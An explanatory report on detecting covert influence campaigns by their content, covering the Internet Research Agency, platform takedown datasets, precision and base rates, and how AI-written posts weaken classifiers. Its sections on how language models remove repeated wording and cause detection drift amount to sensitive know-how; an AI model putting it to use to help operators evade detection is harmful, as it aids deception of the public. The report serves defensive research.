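# Detecting coordinated influence campaigns by their content when AI models write the posts

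## Influence campaigns, troll farms and the meaning of content-based detection

An influence campaign is an organised effort to sway public opinion through accounts or websites that hide who runs them. States run some of these campaigns, and commercial firms run others for clients. A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to post under false identities.

Investigators detect influence campaigns using two kinds of evidence. Behavioural signals include when accounts post, what they share and whom they follow. Content-based detection uses only the words, claims and pictures in the posts. It assumes that people working for the same campaign will publish more similar material than unrelated people would. Researchers based this assumption on campaigns written by hired people. It now needs re-examining, because Meta found generative AI in every covert network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial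 Threat Report* (2026). The uses ranged from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

### The Internet Research Agency

The best-known troll farm is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that worked from 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from a US indictment of February 2018, whose full text appears in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. Prosecutors alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people, had separate departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation, and by July 2016 had assigned more than eighty staff to a project aimed at the American public. These employees posed as Americans. They worked day and night shifts to suit US time zones and used a list of US holidays to post what an American might post on those days. The agency closed in 2023, according to Meta, but in 2026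 Meta removed a Russian network some of whose operators had earlier been suspected of ties to the agency.

The agency's internal documents matter more for content detection than its size. According to prosecutors, managers circulated an outline of themes for future posts in February 2016. That September, an internal review criticized the employee responsible for a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton.

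The Russian-language staff worked from written briefs, and Global Voices (2015) translated parts of some that the journalist Andrei Soshnikov had obtained. A post had to use set keywords in its headline and body, include a picture or video on the subject, ideally from the agency's own creative department, and run to at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 at night. Managers did not count posts that broke any of these rules. The brief for 28 February 2015, the day after the murder of the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov, also gave a "main idea", that Ukrainian figures might have been involved in the death and that the killing was a provocation meant to bring the opposition on to the streets. The same day "Natalya Drozdova", an invented woman with a blog and four social media profiles, wrote that she had been reading about the murder since morning and was increasingly convinced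 that it was a provocation to get people out on the streets. Most of her posts had nothing to do with politics. One asked for advice after a quarrel with a shopping-mall janitor about a baby carriage. Such posts make an account look genuine. They also weaken the signal for a detector that averages over everything an account publishes, because most of the content is harmless.

Marat Burkhard, a blogger who spent two months at the agency, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All* that writers had to produce 135 comments in a twelve-hour shift. They received five keywords for each topic and could not change the grammatical endings, which makes for very odd sentences in Russian. The assignment also specified the conclusion. Burkhard said he met a few fanatics, but most of the staff were young people who wanted the money and would write whatever they had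 to. DFRLab's *The Russians Who Exposed Russia's Trolls* reports a similar impression from Natalya Lvova, who applied for a job there. A coordinator explained that the team had supported one candidate for mayor of Moscow the day before and was now slandering his rival.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for what campaigns do, meaning roughly that a group of accounts works together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy requires that false identities are central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An older version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta removes such networks for the deception, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic.

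A content detector therefore cannot establish a violation by itself, but a cluster of similar posts is a reason to investigate the accounts behind it. If forty accounts post the same claim, that is some evidence that they coordinate and very little evidence that they lie about who they are. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) separate these matters by distinguishing distortion of content, of actors and of processes. They also point out that many posts can converge on one topic with nobody directing them, for instance after a news event or when civil society groups take up an issue at the same time.

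### Why hired writers repeat themselves

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) explains why professional propagandists repeat themselves even though repetition can expose them. The paper studies astroturfing, in which campaign participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. It applies principal–agent theory, which describes a principal who hires an agent but cannot fully observe how hard the agent works. The campaign's organiser wants a crowd of convincing, independent-looking citizens, while the employees have no conviction and want the wage. Inventing a distinct persona and writing something new for it takes effort, which the organiser can check only through close and expensive supervision, so employees put the same or nearly the same text on several accounts. Many employees also turn to the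 same subject at the same moment because their instructions come from the centre, and they post during working hours because they exert themselves only when supervised. People in a real grassroots movement pick up messages from friends, alter them and pass them on, so their posts vary more and spread over a longer time.

Schoch and colleagues looked for these traces in every campaign that Twitter had disclosed by February 2021, and in a South Korean secret service operation from the 2012 election. Of these 46 campaigns, they concentrated on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both had posted an identical message within one minute, or if both had reposted the same message within one minute on at least ten occasions. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts were linked to another account in the campaign. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign the figure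 was above 80%, compared with about 1% of ordinary users in the United States with a similar level of activity. Campaign accounts also posted mainly during office hours and went quiet on days off, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. To check the theory, the researchers examined a genuine German movement in favour of Covid vaccination, which had some open coordination, and found no more synchronised copying there than among random users.

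Twitter may have found some of these campaigns by a similar method, which would inflate the 74%. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes the South Korean case valuable, because its account names came from the laptops of secret service agents. The measure also combines identical content with timing and counts reposts as well as original writing, so the 74% is weak evidence of how many accounts a detector would find from the text alone.

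The theory is harder to test than the pattern, because nobody observed the employees' effort, and two identical posts could come from a lazy writer or from a manager who ordered the copy. Both seem to have happened in St Petersburg. Burkhard told RFE/RL that style didn't matter as long as the keywords were there, so a writer who recycled phrases was doing roughly what the managers paid for. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) independently supports the picture of bored wage-earners. It found that the agency's English-language tweeting fell by 35% on Russian public holidays.

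The difference between the two causes, the writer's idleness and the manager's instructions, becomes important once a model does the writing.

### Three tasks with one name

"Content-based detection" covers three tasks, each of which requires different data to answer a different question. Suppose a campaign is trying to turn the people of a coastal town against a new wind farm, and one of its accounts posts: "My power bill doubled and the fish are gone. Ask the mayor who got paid for those turbines."

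One task is to recognise posts from a campaign that investigators already know. They train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort items) on posts from accounts exposed last spring and posts from organic accounts. The classifier then scores the new message. If last spring's accounts also posted about fish, bills and bribes, the message will score high, even if it is the only one of its kind that day. If the campaign used to write about vaccines, or if nobody has exposed it yet, the classifier has little basis for recognising the message.

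A program can look for accounts that post similar material even if no campaign has been exposed before. For example, it can compare one resident's complaint about fish, bills and the mayor's money with everything else that people in the town posted that month. If thirty accounts with no visible connection made the same complaints in the same order, an analyst has a group to investigate. The accounts could also belong to thirty real residents whose bills arrived on the same morning.

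A third task is to recognise machine-made text or images. The detector looks for statistical traces of a language model, whatever the message says, so it will flag a resident's complaint that a chatbot tidied up and pass the same complaint from a paid human writer. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that such detectors judge individual messages rather than coordination, and that their reliability on short posts in several languages is limited. Campaign text is also harder to detect because people may edit it, translate it or mix it with authentic quotations, as *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) notes. Even a correct verdict doesn't reveal what the operator asked the model to do, which *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identifies as what an investigator most wants to know.

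Confusing these tasks causes a good deal of trouble in practice. A vendor whose tool recognises machine-written posts 95% of the time has not shown that it finds campaigns. A classifier that does very well on last year's campaign may be useless against a new one. Anyone judging a detector should first establish which of the three tasks it performs.

### Wording, theme and appearance

Posts can share phrases, hashtags, keywords or spelling mistakes. They can also share a theme, making the same claim or telling the same story in different words. Or they can look alike, with pictures and videos that have the same layout, typeface, faces or drawing style.

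The agency's briefs made posts similar in wording through compulsory keywords, in theme through the "main idea", and in appearance through pictures from the creative department. Posts can be similar in one of these ways but not the others. "Natalya Drozdova" followed the substance of the Nemtsov brief closely but presented it as her own morning's reading, so a search for copied sentences would probably have missed her.

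Posts from a single organisation also may not share a theme. Almond and colleagues cite earlier research that found enormous variety in theme and approach across the agency's accounts, some of which addressed the American right and others the left. A detector that looks for a common storyline will probably find one project, or one day's brief, and may need other evidence to connect it with the rest of the organisation's work.

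### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A program can find repeated wording by comparing strings of letters. To find repeated themes, it needs some measure of meaning, usually an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Developers commonly train the network on pairs that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or translation. They adjust it until the two members of a pair get similar lists and unrelated items get dissimilar ones. People can't interpret the individual numbers, so the lists are useful only for comparison.

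It helps to picture each list as an arrow. Two numbers give an arrow on a sheet of paper, so many steps across and so many up. Several hundred numbers give an arrow in a space that nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point in the same direction. For two lists $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

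where $\lVert a\rVert$, the length of the arrow, is the square root of $a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_n^2$. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

If each embedding has only two numbers, the wind farm message might be (3, 4) and a paraphrase of it (4, 3). Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 divided by 5 × 5, or 0.96. A football post at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the wind farm message, because 12 − 12 = 0. A post at (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1, because its arrow points in the same direction as the message's, even though it is twice as long.

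Embeddings often reflect a post's topic more than its opinion. A post that defends the wind farm and mentions bills, fish and the mayor may therefore score as more similar to the campaign's message than another attack on the mayor that never mentions turbines. A similarity score of 0.8 may indicate a near-copy with one embedding model but only a shared subject with another, so an analyst has to set a new threshold for each model and each set of posts.

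### What a language model changes

People who run influence campaigns repeat text partly because copying it from one account to the next saves work. A language model removes that reason, since it can write the fortieth version of the wind farm complaint as easily as the first, in the voice of a fisherman, a nurse or a student. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, who went on to plant reworded campaigns among real Telegram messages, observe that language models remove much of the surface overlap between messages with no extra effort, because each message can be a new paraphrase or a translation. They regard multilingual embeddings as a natural candidate for recovering the similarity that remains.

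The campaign still has a message, though. Forty accounts that each complain about something different will not turn a town against a wind farm. An operator can dilute the message with more cover posts or split it into a dozen sub-claims, but both weaken the campaign because fewer people see the claim and they see it less often.

Someone must still write the instructions. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) likened using a language model to dealing with a remote employee through a text window, and that employee needs a brief. If forty accounts use the same prompt, their posts will tend to share whatever it specifies, such as the main idea, any required keywords, and perhaps the length and tone. Similarly, giving one description to one image generator may replace the creative department's house style with another.

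The employment problem may also have moved from the people who write posts to the people who write prompts. The person typing the prompts can be a hired worker with a quota who cares as little about the fishermen as Burkhard's colleagues cared about Obama. The reasoning of Schoch and colleagues suggests that such a worker would reuse prompts and publish the output without reading it closely.

Of the three regularities, wording should weaken most when AI models write the posts and theme least, with appearance somewhere between, depending on how the operator makes the images. But theme is less useful for telling campaign accounts from ordinary users, because ordinary users constantly agree with one another. Copying separated the two groups so well in the Twitter data because ordinary users hardly ever publish the same original sentence within the same minute. A detector that has to rely on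 theme is looking for something the campaign shares with everyone in the town who sincerely dislikes the wind farm.

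## Obtaining known cases and measuring a detector's errors

Researchers can measure how often a detector mistakes sincere opponents of the wind farm for campaign accounts only if they already know which accounts are which. This knowledge, called ground truth, is scarce because influence campaigns hide who runs them. Known cases come from platforms that removed a campaign, from leaks and investigations, and from researchers who build their own campaigns.

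### Twitter's archive

Research on influence campaigns has relied mainly on data from Twitter, as Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) note in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. In October 2018 Twitter began publishing the posts of accounts that it had removed and linked to states. By early 2022, according to the company (now X), it had released 37 datasets on campaigns from 17 countries. They held more than 200 million posts and nine terabytes of images and video. Twitter then ended the public releases and gave new data only to the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of academics, journalists and non-profit researchers it had vetted.

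Published counts of the Twitter archive disagree. *Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025) counts 57 operations and 115,474 accounts removed between 2017 and 2022. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts 23 operations and 84,262 accounts in data up to 2021, while *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) mentions more than 141 datasets from 21 countries. These counts seem to be based on different cut-off dates and ways of dividing the releases into campaigns. Two detectors tested on "the Twitter archive" may therefore have been tested on quite different material.

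The releases stopped soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that on 26 October 2022, the day before the purchase, the Consortium received six datasets on networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had been preparing at least a dozen more. *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023) reported that by January 2023 nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees on the programme had left and members had received nothing for at least two months. The next month Twitter announced that it would end free academic access to its data interface, which researchers had used to collect posts from ordinary users for comparison. The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies because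 of Musk's restrictions.

X kept offering the public part of the archive for some time, but Bastos reports that the company has since deleted the data. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) also describes it as no longer available from Twitter. Copies survive elsewhere. Seckin and colleagues have deposited anonymised data on 26 of the campaigns in a public repository, together with 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts.

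X has started announcing takedowns again, with much less detail. In August 2026 it reported about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which some 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta complains that X did not explain what the rest did or whether anyone read their posts. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that in October X suspended 13,000 accounts it linked to Iran, China and Russia, without giving a figure for each country.

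### What a takedown label leaves out

A platform can label only the campaigns it has caught, which biases a test most when the detector resembles the platform's own method. If Twitter found half of a campaign's accounts by searching for copied posts, and missed the other half because the people running them wrote original posts, a researcher's copy detector would find nearly every labelled account, and the missed accounts would be counted as ordinary users. Platforms' labels do have gaps. According to DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as parts of covert networks, including 81 linked to China.

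Platforms also have evidence that doesn't depend on wording, such as IP addresses, login patterns and device information. Labels based on this evidence allow a fair test of a content detector, but outsiders usually can't tell how Twitter identified a given account.

Bastos notes that the archive is also limited to networks that Twitter could tie to state-affiliated bodies, though a few belonged to political parties. High recall on the archive is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a campaign run by a commercial firm for a private client.

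Twitter labelled accounts rather than the individual posts that a content detector reads. Each dataset contains an account's surviving history, whether or not a given post served the campaign. If an operator hijacked a real person's account, that person's old posts carry the campaign label too. Wang and colleagues state that they treat everything a labelled account did as part of the operation. A classifier trained on that assumption may learn to flag ordinary posts like the former owner's. The datasets also lack deleted posts, which matters if a campaign removed its most revealing messages.

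Other platforms have released less. Seckin and colleagues list 944 suspicious accounts that Reddit identified and 3,517 Facebook advertisements that the Internet Research Agency bought and a committee of the US House of Representatives published. Meta maintains a research archive of influence operations but has not yet given academics data comparable to Twitter's, according to Bastos. Telegram publishes no takedown data.

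Leaks and investigations, which produced the South Korean account names and the St Petersburg briefs, avoid the platform's bias because what they reveal doesn't depend on what a detector noticed. A leaked brief also lets a researcher compare the posts with the instructions behind them. But leaks are rare, and each covers only the part of an organisation that one insider or investigator could reach. AI developers are now another source because they can see what an operator asked a model to write. Their cases will over-represent operators who use a hosted service rather than run a downloaded model on their own machines.

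### Campaigns that researchers make

A researcher who builds a campaign knows every account in it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did this by inserting invented channels into a collection of real Telegram messages, using fictional claims and posting nothing on Telegram itself. The weakness of this method is that the invented campaign may be unrealistic. Their channels had two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts, and the cover posts all drew on the same day's headlines. When they also replaced the real background channels with simulated ones, the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real channels, so a detector's false positives on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on real channels.

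The rules of a simulation also shape what its participants write. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 student teams built bots to sway a fictional election among 4,000 AI-driven citizens. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of the platform's content. The scoring rewarded engagement, so most teams tried to post as much as possible. The competition also had no defending side, so the teams had less reason to be discreet than a real operator who expects to lose accounts.

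Even genuine cases can make a poor test. In *Detecting FIMI*, Margaros, Paparrigopoulos and colleagues (2026) assembled material that police partners in Greece and Ukraine used to try out investigative tools. They warn that a language model may recognise publicly documented examples from its training instead of working out the answer. The Internet Research Agency's posts have been public for years, so a language model asked to classify them may well have seen them before, perhaps with the label attached.

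### How much AI-written material carries labels

The Twitter archive is of little help here. The six datasets from October 2022 predate ChatGPT's release by about a month, so the archive essentially contains posts written by people and simple scripts.

The fox8 dataset contains 1,140 accounts from a real botnet that wrote its posts with ChatGPT, and 1,140 genuine human accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes the botnet as spreading harmful content such as cryptocurrency scams. A scammer needs only a few people to click and doesn't have to change public opinion, so fox8 is a doubtful guide to the shared storylines of a political campaign.

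The rest of the documented material is mostly simulated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated 20 kinds of campaign in three versions each. They released the labels but withheld the texts and prompts to prevent misuse, although other researchers can request the generator. Judging by Meta's latest threat report, platform companies have far more real examples than the researchers who might check their detectors.

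### Recall, precision and the base rate

A detector can miss campaign accounts or flag organic ones. Recall is the share of campaign accounts it finds, and the false positive rate is the share of organic accounts it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, which is what an analyst sees when reviewing the list of suspects. It depends heavily on how rare campaign accounts are.

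Suppose 100,000 accounts post about the region around the wind farm, and 200 of them belong to the campaign. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 160 campaign accounts and 998 of the 99,800 organic accounts. Only 160 of the 1,158 flagged accounts belong to the campaign, so precision is about 14%. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall stays the same, the detector flags about 100 organic accounts and precision rises to about 62%.

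In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of accounts that belong to the campaign,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

At a precision of 14%, about one in seven flagged accounts belongs to the campaign. That may be good enough for a team that investigates each account by hand, but a platform that suspended every flagged account would remove about six real people for each campaign account.

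The share of campaign accounts in a test set can differ greatly from the share on any real platform. Pote and colleagues report account counts, after some filtering, for the 26 campaigns whose data Seckin and colleagues prepared. The dataset for a campaign from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates has 224 campaign accounts and 242 organic ones, while the dataset for a Russian campaign has 20 campaign accounts and 25,550 organic ones. The detector from the example would have a precision of 99% on the first and 6% on the second, even though its error rates would be the same on both. Neither ratio measures how common campaign accounts were on Twitter, because both depend on how many comparison accounts the researchers collected.

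Small test sets also make it hard to show that a false positive rate is low. A detector that flagged none of the 1,140 human accounts in fox8 would have a measured false positive rate of zero, but at the usual 95% confidence level its true rate could be as high as 0.26%. In the wind farm example, that rate would reduce precision to 38%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 organic accounts with no errors, or a larger number with a few.

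### Measures of ranking

Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an account. Researchers often want to judge the scores before choosing a threshold, and ROC-AUC lets them do this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every campaign account scores higher than every organic account. The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at each possible threshold.

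To calculate average precision, the tester goes down the ranking from the top, as an analyst does, notes the precision so far at each campaign account, and averages those figures. If the three campaign accounts rank first, third and tenth, the precision figures are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and average precision is 0.66.

The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same detector. Suppose that in the wind farm example 1,000 organic accounts score highest, followed by all 200 campaign accounts and then everyone else. ROC-AUC is 0.99, because each campaign account outranks 98,800 of the 99,800 organic ones. But an analyst who checks the top 1,000 accounts finds none from the campaign, and average precision is only 0.09. Guessing would give about 0.002, so the detector is better than chance, but an analyst could hardly work with it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found a smaller gap for one quiet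 Telegram campaign, where ROC-AUC was 0.87 and average precision 0.18. Judging a detector therefore requires average precision and the share of campaign accounts in the test, as well as ROC-AUC.

### Choosing the accounts to test on

If a researcher shuffles a campaign's posts and holds back a fifth for testing, posts written to the same brief will appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier trained on half of the St Petersburg posts about Nemtsov's murder can recognise the other half from that day's keywords alone. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones removes this advantage. It also better reflects real use, where news topics change and the operator may switch to another language model.

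Testing a detector on later months still leaves posts from the same organisation in both the training and test data. To learn whether the detector can find a new campaign, the tester has to exclude an entire campaign from training. Datasets with different names can belong to the same campaign. In the collection of Seckin and colleagues, three of the Iranian datasets could count as one campaign according to the platform's documentation, and so could two of the Russian ones. Training a detector on one of those Iranian datasets and testing it on another is therefore a poor test of whether it can find a new campaign.

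The choice of organic accounts affects the result just as much. Most people seldom post about politics, so a classifier that compares propagandists with random users may only be detecting an interest in politics. To address this, Alizadeh and colleagues combined random accounts with followers of at least five American politicians, and Vargas and colleagues used members of Congress and the British Parliament, among other groups. Seckin and colleagues tied their comparison accounts more closely to the campaigns by looking for accounts that had used the same hashtag as a campaign account on the same day.

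They describe flaws in their method. They collected whole histories, sometimes years long, from campaign accounts, but at most 100 posts, all from matching days, from each comparison account. A carelessly built classifier could separate the two groups by the amount and variety of text. Popular hashtags also attract spammers. If a network promoting a cryptocurrency used one of the campaign's hashtags, its accounts entered the data as organic, and a detector that correctly flagged them as coordinated would have a lower measured precision. A tester should therefore read the highest-scoring "false positives" before accepting the precision figure.

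An overall false positive rate can also hide whether the errors fall mostly on one group. In the wind farm example, the 998 wrongly flagged people are 1% of the organic accounts. If all of them are among the 5,000 residents who openly oppose the turbines, the detector flags about one opponent in five and no supporters. In the Telegram experiment, at a threshold low enough to catch most of a quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli channels, though there were only eight. Reporting the size and false positive rate of each political community would show these differences. The consequences go beyond mistaken suspensions. DiResta warns that foreign involvement can become an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition, and gives the American dispute over data centres as an example.

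### People and a model working from the same brief

To measure how AI writing affects detection, an experimenter needs two campaigns that differ only in who wrote them. The experimenter could give a brief like those from St Petersburg to both paid writers and an operator with a language model. Each side would write for the same number of accounts and produce the same number of cover posts. The experimenter would then give both sets of posts the same posting times and insert each set separately into the same month of posts by organic accounts.

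The same detector then scores both, using a threshold fixed beforehand to flag, say, 0.1% of the organic accounts. If it finds 70% of the writers' accounts and 40% of the model's, AI writing has lowered its recall by 30 percentage points. Fixing the false positive rate is fairer than choosing whichever threshold catches most of the campaign, because an analyst facing an unknown campaign could not choose a threshold that way.

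The human writers should be paid by the post and given a quota like the one Burkhard described, because volunteers who took care over every post would be harder to detect than a real troll farm. The person running the model should also have a quota and be free to reuse prompts. A group of closely supervised writers would help separate the two causes of similarity, since they would have the same brief but less opportunity to be idle. Another group could edit the model's drafts.

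The experiment would also need many briefs and several models. Forty accounts run from one prompt give only one observation of how a model handles a brief, however many posts they publish. If a tester treated each post as independent, the error margins would be too narrow, because the result might change with a different prompt.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison in full. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested model-written campaigns, with known members, a real background and the same detectors throughout, but they did not include a human-written campaign. In one of their conditions every channel posts an identical text, which imitates the simplest kind of troll farm except that a model wrote the text. Studies of the Twitter archive give results for human-written campaigns, but they cover a different platform and different years, and they use different comparison accounts. If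 a detector scored 0.95 on the archive and 0.85 on the Telegram campaigns, any of those differences could explain the drop.

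## Training a classifier on a campaign's past posts

A classifier trained on exposed accounts depends on the campaign's new posts resembling its old ones, which is likely as long as the campaign keeps its staff and aims. The main tests of the method date from the years of human troll farms, so some of the patterns those classifiers learned may have been the writing habits of the people who typed the posts.

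### From old posts to a score

Suppose a platform removes sixty accounts from the wind farm campaign at the end of March. An analyst collects what those accounts posted that month, adds March posts from organic accounts in the same region, and labels each post as campaign or organic. A program then describes each post with a set of numbers called features. These might include the post's length, its number of hashtags, a 1 or a 0 for whether it mentions the mayor, and another for whether it links to a news site. The numbers in an embedding can also be features.

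A training algorithm looks for the combination of features that best separates the two groups. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here the $x$ are the features, the $w$ are their weights, and $b$ is a constant that the algorithm also learns. In the wind farm case, the algorithm might learn a weight of 1.5 for accusing the mayor of taking money, 2 for being at least 700 characters long, and 2 for leaving out "the" where English needs it, with $b=-4$. A post with all three features has $z=1.5$ and a score of 0.82. The analyst then keeps the weights fixed, scores April's posts, and checks the results against the campaign accounts discovered later.

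Information from April can get into the training unnoticed. Analysts often rescale features so that, for instance, length in characters doesn't outweigh the number of hashtags. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that if analysts calculate the scale from the whole dataset before splitting it, no later rigour can fix the results. A feature such as "links to one of the 25 sites that trolls share most" carries the same risk, so the analyst has to draw up that list from March alone.

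### The monthly tests of 2020

*Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) reports the main test of this method on human troll farms. The researchers used posts that the platforms had linked to Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns on Twitter and to a Russian campaign on Reddit, all aimed at the United States. According to *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020), this material covered 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts from late 2015 through 2019. The comparison posts by ordinary Americans came from a collection that New York University had built over many years.

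Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues, in *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, classified each post together with the link it contained. Some features described the post itself, such as its word count, its emotional tone and whether the link led to a news site. Others, which the team called metacontent, described how the post related to everything else people were sharing at the time, such as whether its link led to one of the 25 political sites that trolls shared most. Trolls and ordinary users both linked to local news, but trolls tended to mention different people when they did. The team gives the example of a 2016 post that calls out Hillary Clinton beside a local story where a normal user would have named the mayor. The features also included the time of posting, so the method doesn't rely only on what posts say.

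The classifier had five tasks. Within a single month, it had to separate campaign posts from ordinary ones. It then had to find the campaign's posts in the following month, and find that month's campaign posts from accounts absent from the training data. The last two tasks were to recognise campaign posts in a different data release from the same platform, and to recognise them on one platform after training on another. Alizadeh told Inverse, in *Tracking disinformation using "digital fingerprints"*, that the team worked one month at a time to simulate what an analyst could have found in 2016 with the data then available. Repeating the tasks across months and campaigns produced 463 tests, and the classifier could tell campaign posts from ordinary ones in almost all of them.

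Some campaigns were harder to detect than others. Slashdot's *AI System Detects Posts By Foreign 'Trolls' On Facebook and Twitter* quotes accuracy figures that one of the researchers gave to the Guardian: close to 99% for the Venezuelan campaign, 90% or 91% for the Chinese and around 85% for the Russian. The Venezuelan trolls were easiest to detect because they only retweeted certain people and topics, which normal users don't do. The highest score is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier recognises anyone's writing. Russian posts contained unusual links and odd hashtags, and combined them with mentions of people in strange ways. In early 2016, many linked to far-right sites that didn't fit the rest of the post.

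Accuracy is the share of all posts that a classifier labels correctly, so an accuracy of 85% could mean many missed troll posts, many wrongly flagged ones, or both. The Guardian reported that the posts the system flagged generally did come from trolls, but that it missed some. Precision, the share of flagged posts that do come from the campaign, would be much lower where campaign posts are rare. If one post in 500 came from a campaign, a classifier that mislabelled 15% of campaign posts and 15% of other posts would have a precision of about 1%.

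Alizadeh and colleagues think the method worked because of how troll farms operate. To have influence, a campaign must either say something new, which is easy to spot, or repeat what users are already saying in a large number of posts. The second option requires relatively low-skilled workers, often foreigners, who have to learn what "normal" looks like and whose managers probably judge them by standard measures. Both the training and the measures make their posts consistent, as the briefs did in St Petersburg. A language model can produce that many posts without these workers.

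### How quickly the features go out of date

Even when people wrote the posts, the classifier needed recent examples from a campaign that someone had already partly uncovered, because the combination of features that distinguished a campaign's posts changed from month to month and from one campaign to another. Alizadeh and colleagues could track a campaign into the next month with fairly limited information, but their results worsened the further ahead they predicted. They concluded that no single model would find every campaign. Russian posts also became harder to detect over time, perhaps because the trolls changed tactics after they were exposed, although they also seem to have posted less in 2018.

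Takedowns make this worse. Cody Buntain, one of the authors, pointed out that banning accounts makes it harder to collect data for finding similar ones, and that the operators learn which behaviour to avoid. Buntain suggested that a platform could instead isolate the accounts from other users without telling the operators. The platform could then keep collecting new training posts, but nobody else could.

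This problem is generally called concept drift. The relation between features and labels changes, so a classifier gets worse after deployment. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) measured it with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. A detector conventionally trained on twelve campaigns scored about 0.90 on actors and periods covered by its training, 0.76 on a later period of a known actor, 0.62 on unseen actors and 0.50 on a later period of an unseen actor. The paper's own detector scored 0.74 in the last case. These detectors appear to depend more on account behaviour than on text, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a change in writing. But they suggest that a classifier can become much less useful even before any operator changes who or what writes its posts.

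### Habits of the staff and aims of the campaign

The classifier learns any feature that separates the two groups of posts, whatever its cause. Some features come from the staff, such as favorite phrases or mistakes typical of a Russian speaker's English. Others come from the campaign's aim. As long as the same people pursue the same aim, an analyst has no practical need to distinguish these two kinds of features.

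Suppose that in April the wind farm campaign replaces its writers with a language model and gives it the same brief. The new posts still accuse the mayor, but they are shorter and grammatical. In the example above, $z$ falls to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and the score drops from 0.82 to 0.08. An analyst who flags posts scoring above 0.5 would miss all of them. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey of defences, describes this kind of failure as "model-level detection drift", in which changes in vocabulary, syntax or appearance can lower a detector's performance even when the meaning stays the same.

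The likely effect differs from feature to feature:

| What the classifier learned | Likely origin | After a language model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical slips and favourite phrases | Individual writers | Mostly disappears |
| A typical length | The employer's quota | Changes, unless the prompt repeats the quota |
| National politicians named beside local news links | An attempt to turn attention to a chosen target | Could persist if the operator still chooses the links and targets |
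| Retweets of a few people | The operator's instructions | Persists, since nobody has to write a retweet |
| Accusations against the mayor | The campaign's aim | Persists as long as the aim does |

An analyst can try to make a classifier depend less on the peculiarities of the campaign in its training data. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this for links. For each website $i$ it calculates

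$$\gamma_i=\frac{\text{share of the campaign's links that lead to site } i}{\text{share of ordinary users' links that lead to site } i}$$

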